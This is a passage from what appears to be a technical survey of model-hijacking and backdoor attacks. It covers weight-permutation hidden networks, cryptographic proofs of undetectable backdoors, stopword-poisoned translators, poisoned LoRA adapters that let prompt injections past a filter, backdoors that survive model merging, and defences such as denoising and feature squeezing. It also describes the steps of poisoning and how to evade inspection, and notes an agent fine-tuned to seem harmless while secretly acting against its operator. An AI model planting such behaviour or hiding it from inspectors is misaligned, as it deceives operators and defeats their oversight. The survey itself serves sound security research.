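|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 93.8% | 93.4% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 74.9% | 68.2% | 65.8% |
| SVHN | 97.9% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 96.8% |
| GTSRB | 97.6% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 97.1% |

The batch normalisation columns show better results, but those networks are easier to detect. Each ordering of the weights needs its own set of the averages that batch normalisation records, so an inspector who found four sets in the file would know something was wrong. Group normalisation records no averages and so leaves no such trace, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by seven points even without a hidden network.

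Hidden tasks lose less accuracy in the method of Guo and colleagues than in CAMH, which has to fit both tasks into one function. Their method uses a separate function for each order of the weights. But it has its own limit on classes, because the network needs at least as many outputs as the hidden task has classes. A ten-output model couldn't hide CIFAR-100 without extra outputs.

### Why queries are not enough

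A CAMH attacker can use the second task by uploading a picture. This doesn't work when the second task is hidden by a secret order of the weights, because the server runs the weights in the order it received them. In that order, the network does no better on the hidden task than one with random weights.

To use the hidden network, someone has to rearrange the weights on the server. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) describes doing this when the model loads or while it is in memory, for example with malicious software. But an attacker who can run software on the owner's server could usually load a model of their own, so the hidden network would only save them from bringing in a second large file.

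The method suits other uses better than hijacking. Guo and colleagues imagine a spy at a technology company who hides a proprietary model inside one that the company is about to publish. An accomplice then downloads the public model and rearranges its weights to recover the hidden one. A hidden network could also help an owner run a forbidden task while showing inspectors a model that looks compliant.

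### How hard the hidden network is to find

The inspector has the weights and knows the method and both tasks, but doesn't have the key. They could search for an order of the weights that does well on the hidden task. Guo and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order brings a network's average loss on a labelled dataset below a given threshold. A proposed order is easy to check, but no known algorithm solves every case in a feasible time.

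The claim that detection is computationally infeasible is stronger than the proof supports. NP-completeness means that some cases are hard, and the hard cases in the proof are simple linear models with specially chosen data. Detecting a second network in a trained ResNet-50 might be much easier. The theorem also covers only the search for a good order of the weights, and an inspector might find other signs of a second network in them.

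Even finding an order of the weights that performs well on a second task would be weak evidence that someone hid a network there, because clean networks can have such orders too. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues took a clean network trained only on CIFAR-100 and a separate network trained on CIFAR-10. They rearranged the weights of the CIFAR-100 network to match those of the CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible, and the rearranged network scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10. The same procedure with other clean networks gave 89.5% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and 93.0% to 95.4% on SVHN.

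Rearranging a clean network's weights to match a target network probably works because a large layer contains weights of almost every common size, so nearly every target weight has a close match. An inspector who treated 90% accuracy as proof of a hidden network would accuse honest trainers. The paper gives the error of a real hidden CIFAR-10 network as 8.16%, but its table implies 7.16%. The gap in error between a hidden network and a rearranged clean one is therefore about 2.2 points, rather than the 1.2 points the text implies.

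The length of the key is better evidence of whether someone deliberately stored a second network. Rearranging a clean network's weights to perform a second task takes a list of positions for all of them, and that list contains most of the information about the task. If a short password produces a working second network, someone almost certainly trained the weights to contain it, but an inspector would still have to find the password.

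### What a dishonest trainer can provably hide

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved stronger results, but for backdoors instead of second tasks. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it make a small change to any application so that the model approves it, and it sells this service to applicants.

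Their definition of "undetectable" compares the backdoored model with one from honest training. Let $A$ be any test that runs in a feasible time and outputs 1 when it flags a model. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

$$\big|\Pr[A(\text{backdoored})=1]-\Pr[A(\text{clean})=1]\big| \le \varepsilon$$

for a very small $\varepsilon$, called the test's advantage. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and a test flags 5% of clean models, it can flag at most 6% of backdoored ones.

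A backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that can only query the model. It is white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues proved three results:

| What the inspector can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any model, from any training method | One-way functions exist: functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse |
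| All weights and the training data | Random Fourier Features networks | Certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattice problems, are hard even for quantum computers |
| All weights and the training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA is hard: nobody can efficiently detect a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data |

The query result covers every kind of model and relies on one of the weakest assumptions in cryptography. Seeing altered inputs also doesn't help someone who lacks the key to make new ones. However, Goldwasser and colleagues say that someone who reads the weights may be able to detect the backdoor.

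The results for full access cover far fewer models. They apply to two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only what comes after that layer, whereas modern image classifiers have many layers and training changes them all. For Random Fourier Features, the guarantee holds even if the client chooses the data and can verify that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm, as long as the trainer supplies the random numbers. But anyone who learns how the trainer altered one input to trigger this backdoor can do the same to others.

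Later papers have weakened two of these results. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the advantage for the ReLU networks shrinks towards zero but isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense, which requires it to shrink faster than one over any power of the network's size. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more awkward problem with the Random Fourier Features result. An outsider without the key can efficiently find altered inputs that fool the model more strongly than the ones the key provides, so the key gives its holder no benefit even if the backdoor is undetectable.

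### Attempts to cover modern networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) extends the white-box result to pre-trained image classifiers, including ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The result assumes that sparse PCA is hard. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored models assigned triggered images to the attacker's chosen class 93.5% to 99.6% of the time. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, so a detector that flagged 10% of clean models would flag about 22% of backdoored ones.

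The theorem depends on what counts as a clean model. Nobody knows what distribution the weights of an honestly trained network follow, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with copies of the original with random noise added to their weights. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such copies. They also note that the proof relies on ReLU, while many newer networks use other activation functions.

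The backdoored models were 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copies give the same answers as the original model, provided the original meets a condition on how confident it is. If they do, a buyer could tell a model that had lost eight points from those copies by counting its mistakes on a test set. If the noise caused the loss, the copies don't give the same answers. The theorem could still be true, because it describes what happens as the layers grow, but its guarantee can't fully describe the networks with the largest losses.

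Eggen and colleagues also built backdoors for ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, with high success rates and almost no loss of accuracy. They show that detecting one amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture that this is infeasible in practice, but don't prove that the backdoors are undetectable. Their claim applies only when the buyer has no clean version of the model to compare it with.

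Bogdanov and colleagues have a proof for deep networks, and it holds against inspectors with unlimited computing power. The network must meet three conditions:

- its first layer is random, stays fixed during training and has fewer outputs than inputs;
- its later layers never stretch or shrink differences between inputs by more than a limited factor;
- its inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values.

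For any input, the key gives its holder a different input that the model treats as nearly identical, but it doesn't let them choose the model's answer. If lattice problems are hard, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair as close.

An ordinary classifier breaks the second condition, because reducing hundreds of features to ten scores discards information. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore tested a network that turns pictures of clothes into lists of numbers for another program to classify. Its first layer has $n = 784$ inputs and $m = 256$ outputs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem limits any test's advantage to

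$$\sqrt{m/n} = \sqrt{256/784} = 0.57$$

which would still allow a fairly good detector. The theorem also gives a minimum for the backdoor's strength, which is how many times closer the keyholder's pairs are than the best an outsider can find. On the same rough calculation, this minimum is at most

$$\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}} = \frac{8.4}{448} = 0.02$$

and a backdoor is useful only if its strength is above 1. The theorem therefore guarantees very little at the size they built. In separate tests on a single layer, the key gave pairs hundreds of millions of times closer than the other methods found. But Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that at such strengths their proof of undetectability no longer applies. They think detection would still be infeasible in practice, and leave this as an open question.

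A 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues covers a class of neural networks and language models when the inspector has full access to the weights. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that is still far too slow for practical use. The honest models used for comparison must also contain scrambled programs, so the result doesn't apply to models from ordinary training.

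### What this means for a buyer

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume it might contain a backdoor. This follows for every type of model when the buyer can only query it, because clean test results don't rule out a backdoor, however many queries the buyer sends. When the buyer has the weights, the proofs cover only special networks or rely on unusual definitions of a clean model, so inspection may still work on an ordinary ResNet. The buyer could also try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it.

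The theorems prove that a careful attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors. Nobody has proved anything similar for Chameleon or CAMH, so inspection might still detect these hijacking attacks.

A whole second task is probably harder to hide than a backdoor, because a hijacked model has to do its second task on thousands of new images, whereas the loan model behaves differently only on rare inputs that nobody can find without the key. Guo and colleagues point out that if a trainer simply trains one network on two tasks, an inspector who guesses the second task can test the model on labelled examples of it. CAMH is roughly such a case, although the inspector might also need the noise pattern and would have to work out how the scores encode the answers.

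Goldwasser and colleagues' query result could probably be extended to a second task that works only with a key, though they don't prove this. The result requires only that nobody without the key can find an input on which the model behaves unusually. But the model would also have to contain the means to do the second task, and the result doesn't show that someone reading the weights wouldn't notice them.

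## Hijacking text, multimodal and generative models

An image classifier returns one class or a short list of scores. A translation model's sentence or an image generator's picture has room for hidden information, because a text has many acceptable translations and a generator can draw many plausible faces.

### A class hidden in the wording of a translation

Ditto is the first hijacking attack on text generators. In *Two-in-One*, Si, Backes and colleagues (2023) tested it mainly on a model that translates English into German. The attacker wants to use the translator to sort film reviews into positive and negative. To do this, the attacker submits an English review and works out the answer from the small words in the German translation.

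The attacker supplies only training data, as in Chameleon. But Chameleon disguises the inputs, while Ditto leaves the inputs alone and changes the translations that the model learns from. It relies on stopwords, the very common words such as "the", "but" and "with". The attacker divides the 232 German stopwords in a standard list at random between the two classes, 116 for each, and then prepares the poisoned examples:

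1. They collect labelled reviews and translate them with a public service such as Google Translate.
2. They go through each translation word by word, using BERT to suggest words that could replace the current one or fit in next to it.
3. They score every suggested sentence, keep the best one, and go through it again, five times in all for short reviews and up to 25 times for long ones.
4. They add the original reviews and the altered translations to the owner's training data.

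For a review with label $\ell$, the score of an altered translation $y$ is

$$S(y) = \text{sim}(y, y_0) + \frac{\text{count}(y, H_\ell)}{|y|}$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how close $y$ is in meaning to the unaltered translation $y_0$, $H_\ell$ is the list of stopwords for that label, and the fraction is the share of words in $y$ that come from the list.

To read an answer from the hijacked model, the attacker adds up the stopwords from each list and picks the label with the higher total. A rare word counts slightly more than a common one:

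$$\text{total}(\ell) = \sum_{w \in y,\; w \in H_\ell} \left(1 - \frac{n_w}{N}\right)$$

Here $n_w$ is how often the word $w$ appears among the $N$ stopwords in the attacker's translations.

Suppose the owner's model translates French into English, and the attacker uses only "this", "but" and "its" for positive and "the", "though" and "that" for negative. Google translates a positive review as "The film is long, but the ending works." The attacker changes it to "This film is long, but its ending works." After training on thousands of such pairs, the model translates a new review as "This story is simple, but the cast is superb." If "this" makes up 3% of the stopwords, "but" 4% and "the" 25%, the positive weights add up to 0.97 + 0.96 = 1.93 and the negative weight is 0.75. The attacker labels the review positive, even though the translation includes a word from the negative list. With full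 lists, nearly every word is rare enough to have a weight close to 1, so counting the words from each list might work almost as well.

### How well Ditto works

The table compares each hijacked model with a clean one on the original task. It also compares the hijacked model's ASR with the accuracy of BART, a standard language model, when trained openly for the hijacking task. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure how many words or phrases an output shares with a reference text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. The number of classes is in brackets.

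| Original task | Hijacking task | Clean model | Hijacked model | ASR | BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (BLEU) | Sentiment of film-review sentences (2) | 28.47 | 28.16 | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| Translation (BLEU) | Sentiment of tweets (3) | 28.47 | 28.52 | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Translation (BLEU) | Topic of news articles (4) | 28.47 | 29.01 | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| Translation (BLEU) | Whether a passage answers a question (2) | 28.47 | 28.79 | 82.3% | 92.0% |
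| Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Sentiment of film-review sentences (2) | 40.39 | 40.47 | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-1) | Sentiment of full film reviews (2) | 40.39 | 40.40 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Continuing a text (perplexity) | Sentiment of film-review sentences (2) | 12.66 | 14.05 | 67.5% | 94.4% |

An owner who tested only the original task would notice nothing wrong with the models in the first six rows. The last row is for GPT-2, an early general text generator, whose ASR is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Si and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 can continue a text in so many ways that it often drifts from the input and leaves out the telltale words.

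The attack on the translator needed 63,450 poisoned examples to reach 84.6%. Half as many gave 75.8%, and a tenth as many gave 52.9%, close to guessing. The full set is 1.4% of the roughly 4.6 million training examples, not 0.0139% as the paper states. In the summarisation test, the same reviews would make up about 18% of the training data.

The altered translations are also much easier to spot than the BLEU scores suggest. Ditto altered about 55% of the words in these translations. In one of the paper's examples, it turned "der Teil, wo nichts passiert" ("the part where nothing happens") into "den Teil, indem dort wieder nichts wird", which no German speaker would write. Si and colleagues argue that a few more mistakes won't alarm the owner because text collected from the web is already full of them. That may be true of a missing comma, but not of sentences like this one.

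Si and colleagues checked whether the hijacked model's translations of film reviews looked normal by comparing them with Google's. The hijacked model scored 28.34 and a clean one 28.41. The hijacked model should have scored well above the clean one, because it had also learned from tens of thousands of Google's translations of film reviews. When the researchers went through each training translation only once, and so altered only a quarter of the words, the hijacked model scored 41.88 and the ASR was 53%. The extra alterations that made the attack work therefore lowered the score by more than 13 points.

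The attack has no trigger, so ordinary customers would see these worse translations too. Anyone who asks the hijacked model to translate a film review gets the attacker's choice of small words. The model does seem to learn which kind of text to mark. When two attackers poisoned it with the same review sentences but swapped the word lists, their attacks cancelled each other out and accuracy fell to 49.3%. When one used single sentences and the other used full-length reviews, swapping the lists lowered accuracy by only one to three points.

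### Text carried inside a photograph

The attacker in *Vera Verto* wants a photograph classifier to sort text, so they first turn each text into a picture with a network called the Blender:

$$x_f = D\big(E_1(A(B(t))) \,\|\, E_2(x_c)\big)$$

BERT, written $B$, turns the text $t$ into numbers, and the adapter $A$ rearranges them into a grid that an image network can process. The rest of the Blender works like Chameleon's Camouflager and blends this grid with an ordinary photograph $x_c$ to make the fused image $x_f$. The attacker has already fine-tuned BERT, and trains the other parts with a visual and a semantic loss:

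$$\min \; \lVert x_f - x_c \rVert_2^2 + \lVert L(A(B(t))) - F(x_f) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $F$ gives the image features of the fused picture, and $L$ is a layer that converts the text's numbers to the same length so the attacker can compare the two.

For each attack, the researchers hid 5,000 texts in 100 photographs. The texts were either Yelp reviews rated one to five stars or Sogou news articles on five topics, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

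| Original dataset | Poisoned share of training data | ASR, Yelp | Utility, Yelp | ASR, Sogou | Utility, Sogou |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8% | 65% | 99% | 94% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9% | 68% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) | 50% | 65% | 93% | 95% | 92% |

Star ratings are hard to predict from the text alone, and a classifier trained directly on the reviews gets only about 69%.

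These rates mostly measure how well the Blender passes on a prediction that BERT has already made. When the researchers used a BERT that they hadn't fine-tuned on the reviews, the ASR dropped sharply, and adding more poisoned images did not make up for it. The hijack adds almost nothing to what the attacker can already do, because they could get the same answers from a clean classifier. They would use BERT to predict the rating, then submit an ordinary photograph of the object mapped to it, such as an airplane for one star. The clean model would classify the photograph as "airplane", and the attacker would look up "one star" in the label mapping.

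*Vera Verto* argues that one working example of an unethical task might be enough to get the owner into trouble, even if accuracy is low. That is a better reason for the attack than getting free computing, but the owner could respond that the attacker's own language model did the classifying.

The researchers also suggest a way to hide the wrong labels that random pairing produces, a problem Chameleon does not solve. The attacker trains a classifier on the available photographs, finds the ones it misclassifies with high confidence, and picks by hand those that a person would also struggle to identify.

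### Pictures that change when they shrink

Image generators produce pictures instead of labels. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random numbers into a picture. It learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. *Neeko* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) poisons the training data of such a generator. A hijacked generator of celebrity faces still produces normal-looking faces, but nearly three in ten turn into cartoon characters when shrunk.

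The trick relies on how computers resize images. The simplest method, nearest neighbour, shrinks a picture from 256 × 256 pixels to 32 × 32 by keeping one pixel from each 8 × 8 block. An attacker who controls those 1,024 pixels decides what the small picture shows, even though they are only specks among the 65,536 pixels of the full-size picture.

For a cover image $x_o$ and a small hidden image $x_h$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $\Delta$ that gives the right result after shrinking:

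$$\min_\Delta \; \lVert \Delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert R(x_o + \Delta) - x_h \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$R$ is the shrinking method and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed in any pixel. Solving this separately for 36,000 images took about three and a half days. Chu and colleagues therefore trained a network, the Disguiser, to produce the camouflaged image $x_c$ directly:

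$$\min \; \lambda \lVert x_c - x_o \rVert_1 + (1-\lambda) \lVert R(x_c) - x_h \rVert_1$$

It camouflaged the same number of images in about 100 minutes, after up to five hours of training. Chameleon's features would not work here, because only another network can detect them and the attacker wants a picture that people can see.

In the main tests, 30% of the training images were camouflaged. The hijacked generators produced hidden pictures at nearly the same rate: about 29% of celebrity faces contained a digit, 28% contained a cartoon face, and 22% of chest X-rays contained a cartoon face. Chu and colleagues call these figures attack success rates, but the figures measure how often a hidden picture appears, so 30% would be a perfect result.

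Chu and colleagues measured picture quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower when they are more alike. With digits hidden in CelebA faces, the generator's FID rose by only 1.36, to 4.99. The quality of the hidden pictures varied much more. In a test with StyleGAN2, a face generator, the FID was 6.0 for hidden digits and 42.6 for hidden cartoon faces. Cartoon faces hidden in X-rays scored 69.9, and the quality of the X-rays also fell. They point out that FID is sensitive to resizing and think the hidden pictures look better than the scores suggest.

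An outside customer can't ask for a hidden picture and has to generate three or four images on average to get one. If the service lets customers choose the random numbers, the attacker can learn which ones produce hidden pictures. Moving the image by a few pixels or mirroring it destroys the hidden picture, because the shrinking method then keeps the wrong pixels. Chu and colleagues solved this by training a small decoder together with the Disguiser. The decoder recovered the hidden pictures from all the shifted and mirrored images they checked, but the ordinary pictures got slightly worse.

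*Neeko* has better evidence that poisoning added a second task than most attacks on classifiers do, because an untouched face generator would not be expected to produce faces that turn into cartoon characters when shrunk. The saving in computing is less convincing. Chu and colleagues quote about $2,391 for training a generator of pictures 1,024 pixels wide, but the hidden pictures in their tests are at most 32 pixels wide, and a generator for those would cost far less. Accountability is the more serious problem, since the hidden pictures could be illegal and would come from the owner's service.

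### When the model can already do the second task

All these attacks add a task that the model's owner didn't plan for. A general-purpose language model already does such tasks on request. A user can ask it whether a film review is positive, so an attacker doesn't need to hide the answer in the small words of a translation. Hijacking such a model to do an ordinary task would therefore gain the attacker almost nothing.

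Developers train models to refuse some tasks, and users try to get around this with prompts. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls this "instruction hijacking" and notes that it affects only a single interaction or session. Changing the weights can affect every user of the model, including those who never see a suspicious prompt.

The attacker therefore aims to control when and how the model uses its existing abilities, rather than to add a new one. They plant a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, so that the model passes ordinary tests. This is a backdoor, but its output can vary. For example, a language model trained to disparage a certain politician writes a different answer to every question about them.

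The baseline for judging the attack is now the rate at which a clean model behaves that way under the same conditions, which is usually close to zero.

### Adapters from strangers

Few people retrain a whole language model. Most use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a layer with the weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer uses

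$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, then $B$ and $A$ contain 131,072 numbers between them, compared with nearly 17 million in $W$. People can share such small files easily, and hubs host hundreds of thousands of them.

*LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early study, planted two behaviours in adapters for Llama-2-7B. With one adapter for writing code, the model mentioned "Amazon" in 85% of its answers about OpenAI, compared with none for a clean adapter. With another, the average score for positive tone in its answers about Joe Biden fell from 73 to 30 out of 100. The planted examples made up only 1% to 2% of the fine-tuning data, and the adapters still helped the model write code about as well as a clean one.

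*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measures how few examples an attacker needs to plant a backdoor. The paper's adapter turns a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, into a filter that flags prompt injections, which are inputs that try to override an AI system's instructions. The attacker poisons the training data with malicious prompts that begin with a reference to a certain internet standard and are labeled harmless.

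| Poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones | Triggered injections the filter let through | Accuracy on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 20 | 72.8% | 96.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |

The row for 20 examples averages three training runs, and the others come from one run each. Size did not protect the model, as a version with 7 billion parameters let through 58% of triggered injections after only five poisoned examples. Ditto needed tens of thousands of examples to teach a translator to classify reviews. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but planting a single rule is clearly far easier than planting a whole second task.

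The adapter learned a broader trigger than the one Lelle chose. The Qwen filter let through injections that cited any document in the same series of standards, but mostly ignored similar references to other standards. When he repeated the attack on a Llama model, the filter reacted to the word "per" at the start of the prompt, whatever came after it. An attacker who plants a narrow trigger may therefore get one so broad that honest users could set it off by accident.

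The attacker can also build on an existing adapter instead of creating a useful one from scratch. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) starts from a popular public adapter, trains a poisoned one on top of it, and blends the two, adjusting the proportions until the result behaves like the original on normal inputs. In LoRATK, a later version of the attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trains the planted behaviour once in the model's feed-forward layers, then combines it, without further training, with any adapter that changes only the attention layers. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, retested this and found that the task adapter lost at most about one percentage point of accuracy.

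Users also combine adapters themselves. *LoRango* (2026) describes hidden behaviour in image generators that appears only when a user loads two particular adapters together, so testing each one separately would not reveal it.

### Planted behaviour that survives merging

Merging makes one model out of several by combining their weights, usually because each is good at a different task. In its simplest form, the user adds up the changes that fine-tuning made to a shared base model:

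$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i w_i \,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If the user merges three models and gives each a weight of one third, each model's changes shrink to a third of their size, which can be enough to remove a backdoor by accident. In *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary backdoor in a Llama-3-8B model worked every time before merging and never afterwards.

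Their own attack makes the planted change large enough to survive. The attacker fine-tunes the base model twice on four unrelated datasets, once with poisoned examples and once without, and subtracts the clean weights from the poisoned ones. The difference mostly contains the backdoor. The attacker randomly drops part of it, with larger changes more likely to be kept, then doubles what remains and adds it to the base model. Finally, the attacker fine-tunes the result on the task they intend to advertise, with some poisoned examples included.

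After a user merged the malicious model with two clean ones, the backdoor worked on 92% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the merging method, including on tasks the attacker had known nothing about. With the simplest method, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 74.4% on the task the attacker advertised and by at most one percentage point on the other two. The attacker can't enlarge the planted change freely without losing accuracy, since tripling it instead of doubling it lowered accuracy on the three tasks to between 69% and 75%. The attack also weakened when the user gave the malicious model a small weight in the merge, though a weight of 0.2 still gave a high success rate.

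*Merge Hijacking* makes the merged model answer "merging" whenever the rare word "MG" appears in the input, so despite its name, it doesn't add a second task. The house-number reader in *BADTV* is closer to a true hijack, because it still worked after other task vectors were added and its answers depended on the image. Nobody seems to have shown the same for a merged language model, where a hidden task would have to give an attacker something that simply prompting the model doesn't.

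A planted behaviour can do more damage when the model is an agent that uses software on its owner's behalf. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) fine-tuned an agent to seem harmless in ordinary chat but secretly act against its operator once deployed.

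## Testing a delivered model and filtering its queries

A company that buys or downloads a model usually tests its accuracy on labelled examples it kept back. Hijacked models tend to pass because the attacker trained them to do the original task well.

### Why accuracy tests miss the hijack

The Chameleon attack lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy from 89.7% to 89.2%. A test on $n$ images gives a slightly different result each time the company picks new images, and the standard error for a model with accuracy $p$ is

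$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 89.7% on 1,000 test images, the standard error is 0.96 percentage points, so a clean model would often score anywhere from 87.8% to 91.6%. With 10,000 images the margin is still about 0.6 points either way, and the hijack lowers accuracy by less than that.

A test on 1,000 images would usually reveal the 3.8-point drop in accuracy that Adverse Chameleon caused, but only to a company that knew how accurate a clean model would be. To find out, it would have to train one itself, which is the work it outsourced. In practice, it can only check whether the delivered model meets the minimum accuracy in the contract.

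In tests by Salem and colleagues, both hijacked face classifiers were more accurate than the clean one, so a buyer who chose the most accurate of the three would get a hijacked model. Similarly, He and colleagues expect high accuracy to help their attack when users choose among many similar models on a model hub.

The owner therefore needs to check something other than accuracy on the original task. Li and colleagues had already designed a defence against their own hijacking attack, HijackFL, when Shi and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no dedicated defences against model hijacking existed. In August 2026, Zhong and colleagues published SEEK in the journal *Neural Networks* and presented it as a defence made for model hijacking, though it appears to be meant for text models. Most of the defences that researchers have measured protect image classifiers and were built to stop backdoors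 or adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model give a wrong answer.

### Cleaning the images first

Chameleon hides a digit in a photograph as a faint pattern, so an owner might stop the attack by removing faint patterns from every image before it reaches the model. Adding random noise would be the simplest way, but Salem and colleagues expect it to harm the original task too. They instead tested an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. They trained it on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, so it rebuilds what is typical of them and tends to lose everything else.

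The autoencoder reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99% to 11.1% for digits, which is about the same as guessing, and from 73.7% to 18.4% for faces. The face classes are very unequal in size, so 18.4% is probably no better than always naming the most common one. But the autoencoder also left both models too inaccurate on their original task for almost any use. Accuracy fell by 37.2 points to about 52% in the model hijacked with digits, and by 41.6 points to about 44% in the one hijacked with faces.

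This test may make the defence look worse than it is, because the model was trained on sharp photographs but had to classify rebuilt ones. Salem and colleagues suggest denoising the training images as well as the queries, but they tested denoising only on the queries. A model trained on rebuilt photographs should lose less accuracy. The autoencoder might also remove the hidden digits from the poisoned training images, in which case the model would never learn the second task. However, an attacker who knew about the autoencoder could include it when training the Camouflager, so that the hidden digits survive it.

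He and colleagues tried four filters on CAMH, using the ResNet-34 traffic-sign model that they had hijacked to read house numbers.

- **Wavelet denoising** separates an image into coarse shapes and fine details and removes the weakest details.
- **A median filter** replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it.
- **A bilateral filter** averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, which smooths flat areas and keeps edges.
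- **An autoencoder** rebuilds the image, as in the Chameleon test.

| Filter | Accuracy on traffic signs | Points lost by the owner | Accuracy on house numbers | Points lost by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.82% | – | 91.82% | – |
| Wavelet | 87.43% | 3.39 | 91.15% | 0.67 |
| Median | 88.81% | 2.01 | 90.10% | 1.72 |
| Bilateral | 30.62% | 60.20 | 71.17% | 20.65 |
| Autoencoder | 35.65% | 55.17 | 69.75% | 22.07 |

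Every filter harmed the owner's task more than the attacker's. Even with the autoencoder, the hijacked model still recognized about 70% of the house numbers.

CAMH still works after filtering because its second task doesn't depend on faint details. The attacker sends an ordinary photograph of a house number with noise added, and any filter that leaves a traffic sign recognisable will probably leave a large digit recognisable too. The choice of tasks also helps the attacker, since ten digits are easier to tell apart in a blurred image than 43 signs, many of which differ only in a small symbol.

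The bilateral filter that cut accuracy from 91% to 31% must have been set very high, because a mild one changes a picture very little. He and colleagues don't give the settings, and a weaker filter would presumably have done less damage to both tasks. They also tested only this one pair of tasks.

### Comparing answers before and after a change

An owner can also simplify the image and see whether the model's answer changes. This method, called feature squeezing, was designed to catch adversarial examples. Let $s(x)$ be a simplified version of the image $x$, made for example by using fewer shades of each colour. The owner rejects the query if

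$$\lVert f(x) - f(s(x)) \rVert > \tau$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $\tau$ is a threshold. An ordinary photograph of a ship should still look like a ship after simplification. An image that gets its label from carefully tuned pixels may not keep that label.

Li and colleagues tested this on HijackFL, whose cloaks are carefully tuned patterns of this kind. They chose a strict and a loose threshold for each original task. The results for ResNet-18 are below, with utility before ASR.

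| Original task | Hijacking task | No defence | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nine MNIST digits | 88.0% / 92.8% | 57.4% / 12.2% | 86.4% / 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine traffic signs | 88.0% / 75.5% | 57.8% / 12.7% | 86.3% / 71.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | Ten MNIST digits | 54.6% / 79.8% | 23.9% / 11.8% | 49.7% / 57.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | Ten traffic signs | 54.6% / 67.3% | 24.0% / 12.1% | 49.7% / 55.4% |

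The strict threshold stopped the attack but rejected so many legitimate photographs that utility fell by about 30 points. The loose threshold let most of the attack through.

For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues tested only two thresholds, 3 and 15. A value between them, such as 6 or 8, might stop much of the attack with a loss of utility that some owners would accept. The TinyImageNet results hint at this, because the loose threshold there lowered the ASR for digits by 22 points and utility by only five.

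### Measuring the model's confidence

Another group of defences looks at how confident the model is. The usual measure is entropy, which for the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_C$ is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An owner could try to block hijacking queries by rejecting any query whose output entropy is outside the normal range. For a ten-class model, entropy ranges from 0 bits, when all the probability is on one class, to 3.32 bits, when every class gets 10%. The filter would work only if hijacking queries made the model less certain or more certain than usual.

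Salem and colleagues plotted the entropy of a hijacked CIFAR-10 model's outputs for clean photographs and for camouflaged samples. The two distributions overlapped, so any threshold that caught many camouflaged samples would also reject many clean photographs. This overlap is expected, because training on tens of thousands of camouflaged samples with fixed labels made the model confident about them, just as it did for photographs. The owner would also need examples of camouflaged samples to choose a good threshold, and would have them only if they already knew about the attack.

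STRIP, a defence against backdoors, disturbs the query before measuring entropy. The owner blends the image with a series of other images $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and averages the entropy of the model's answers:

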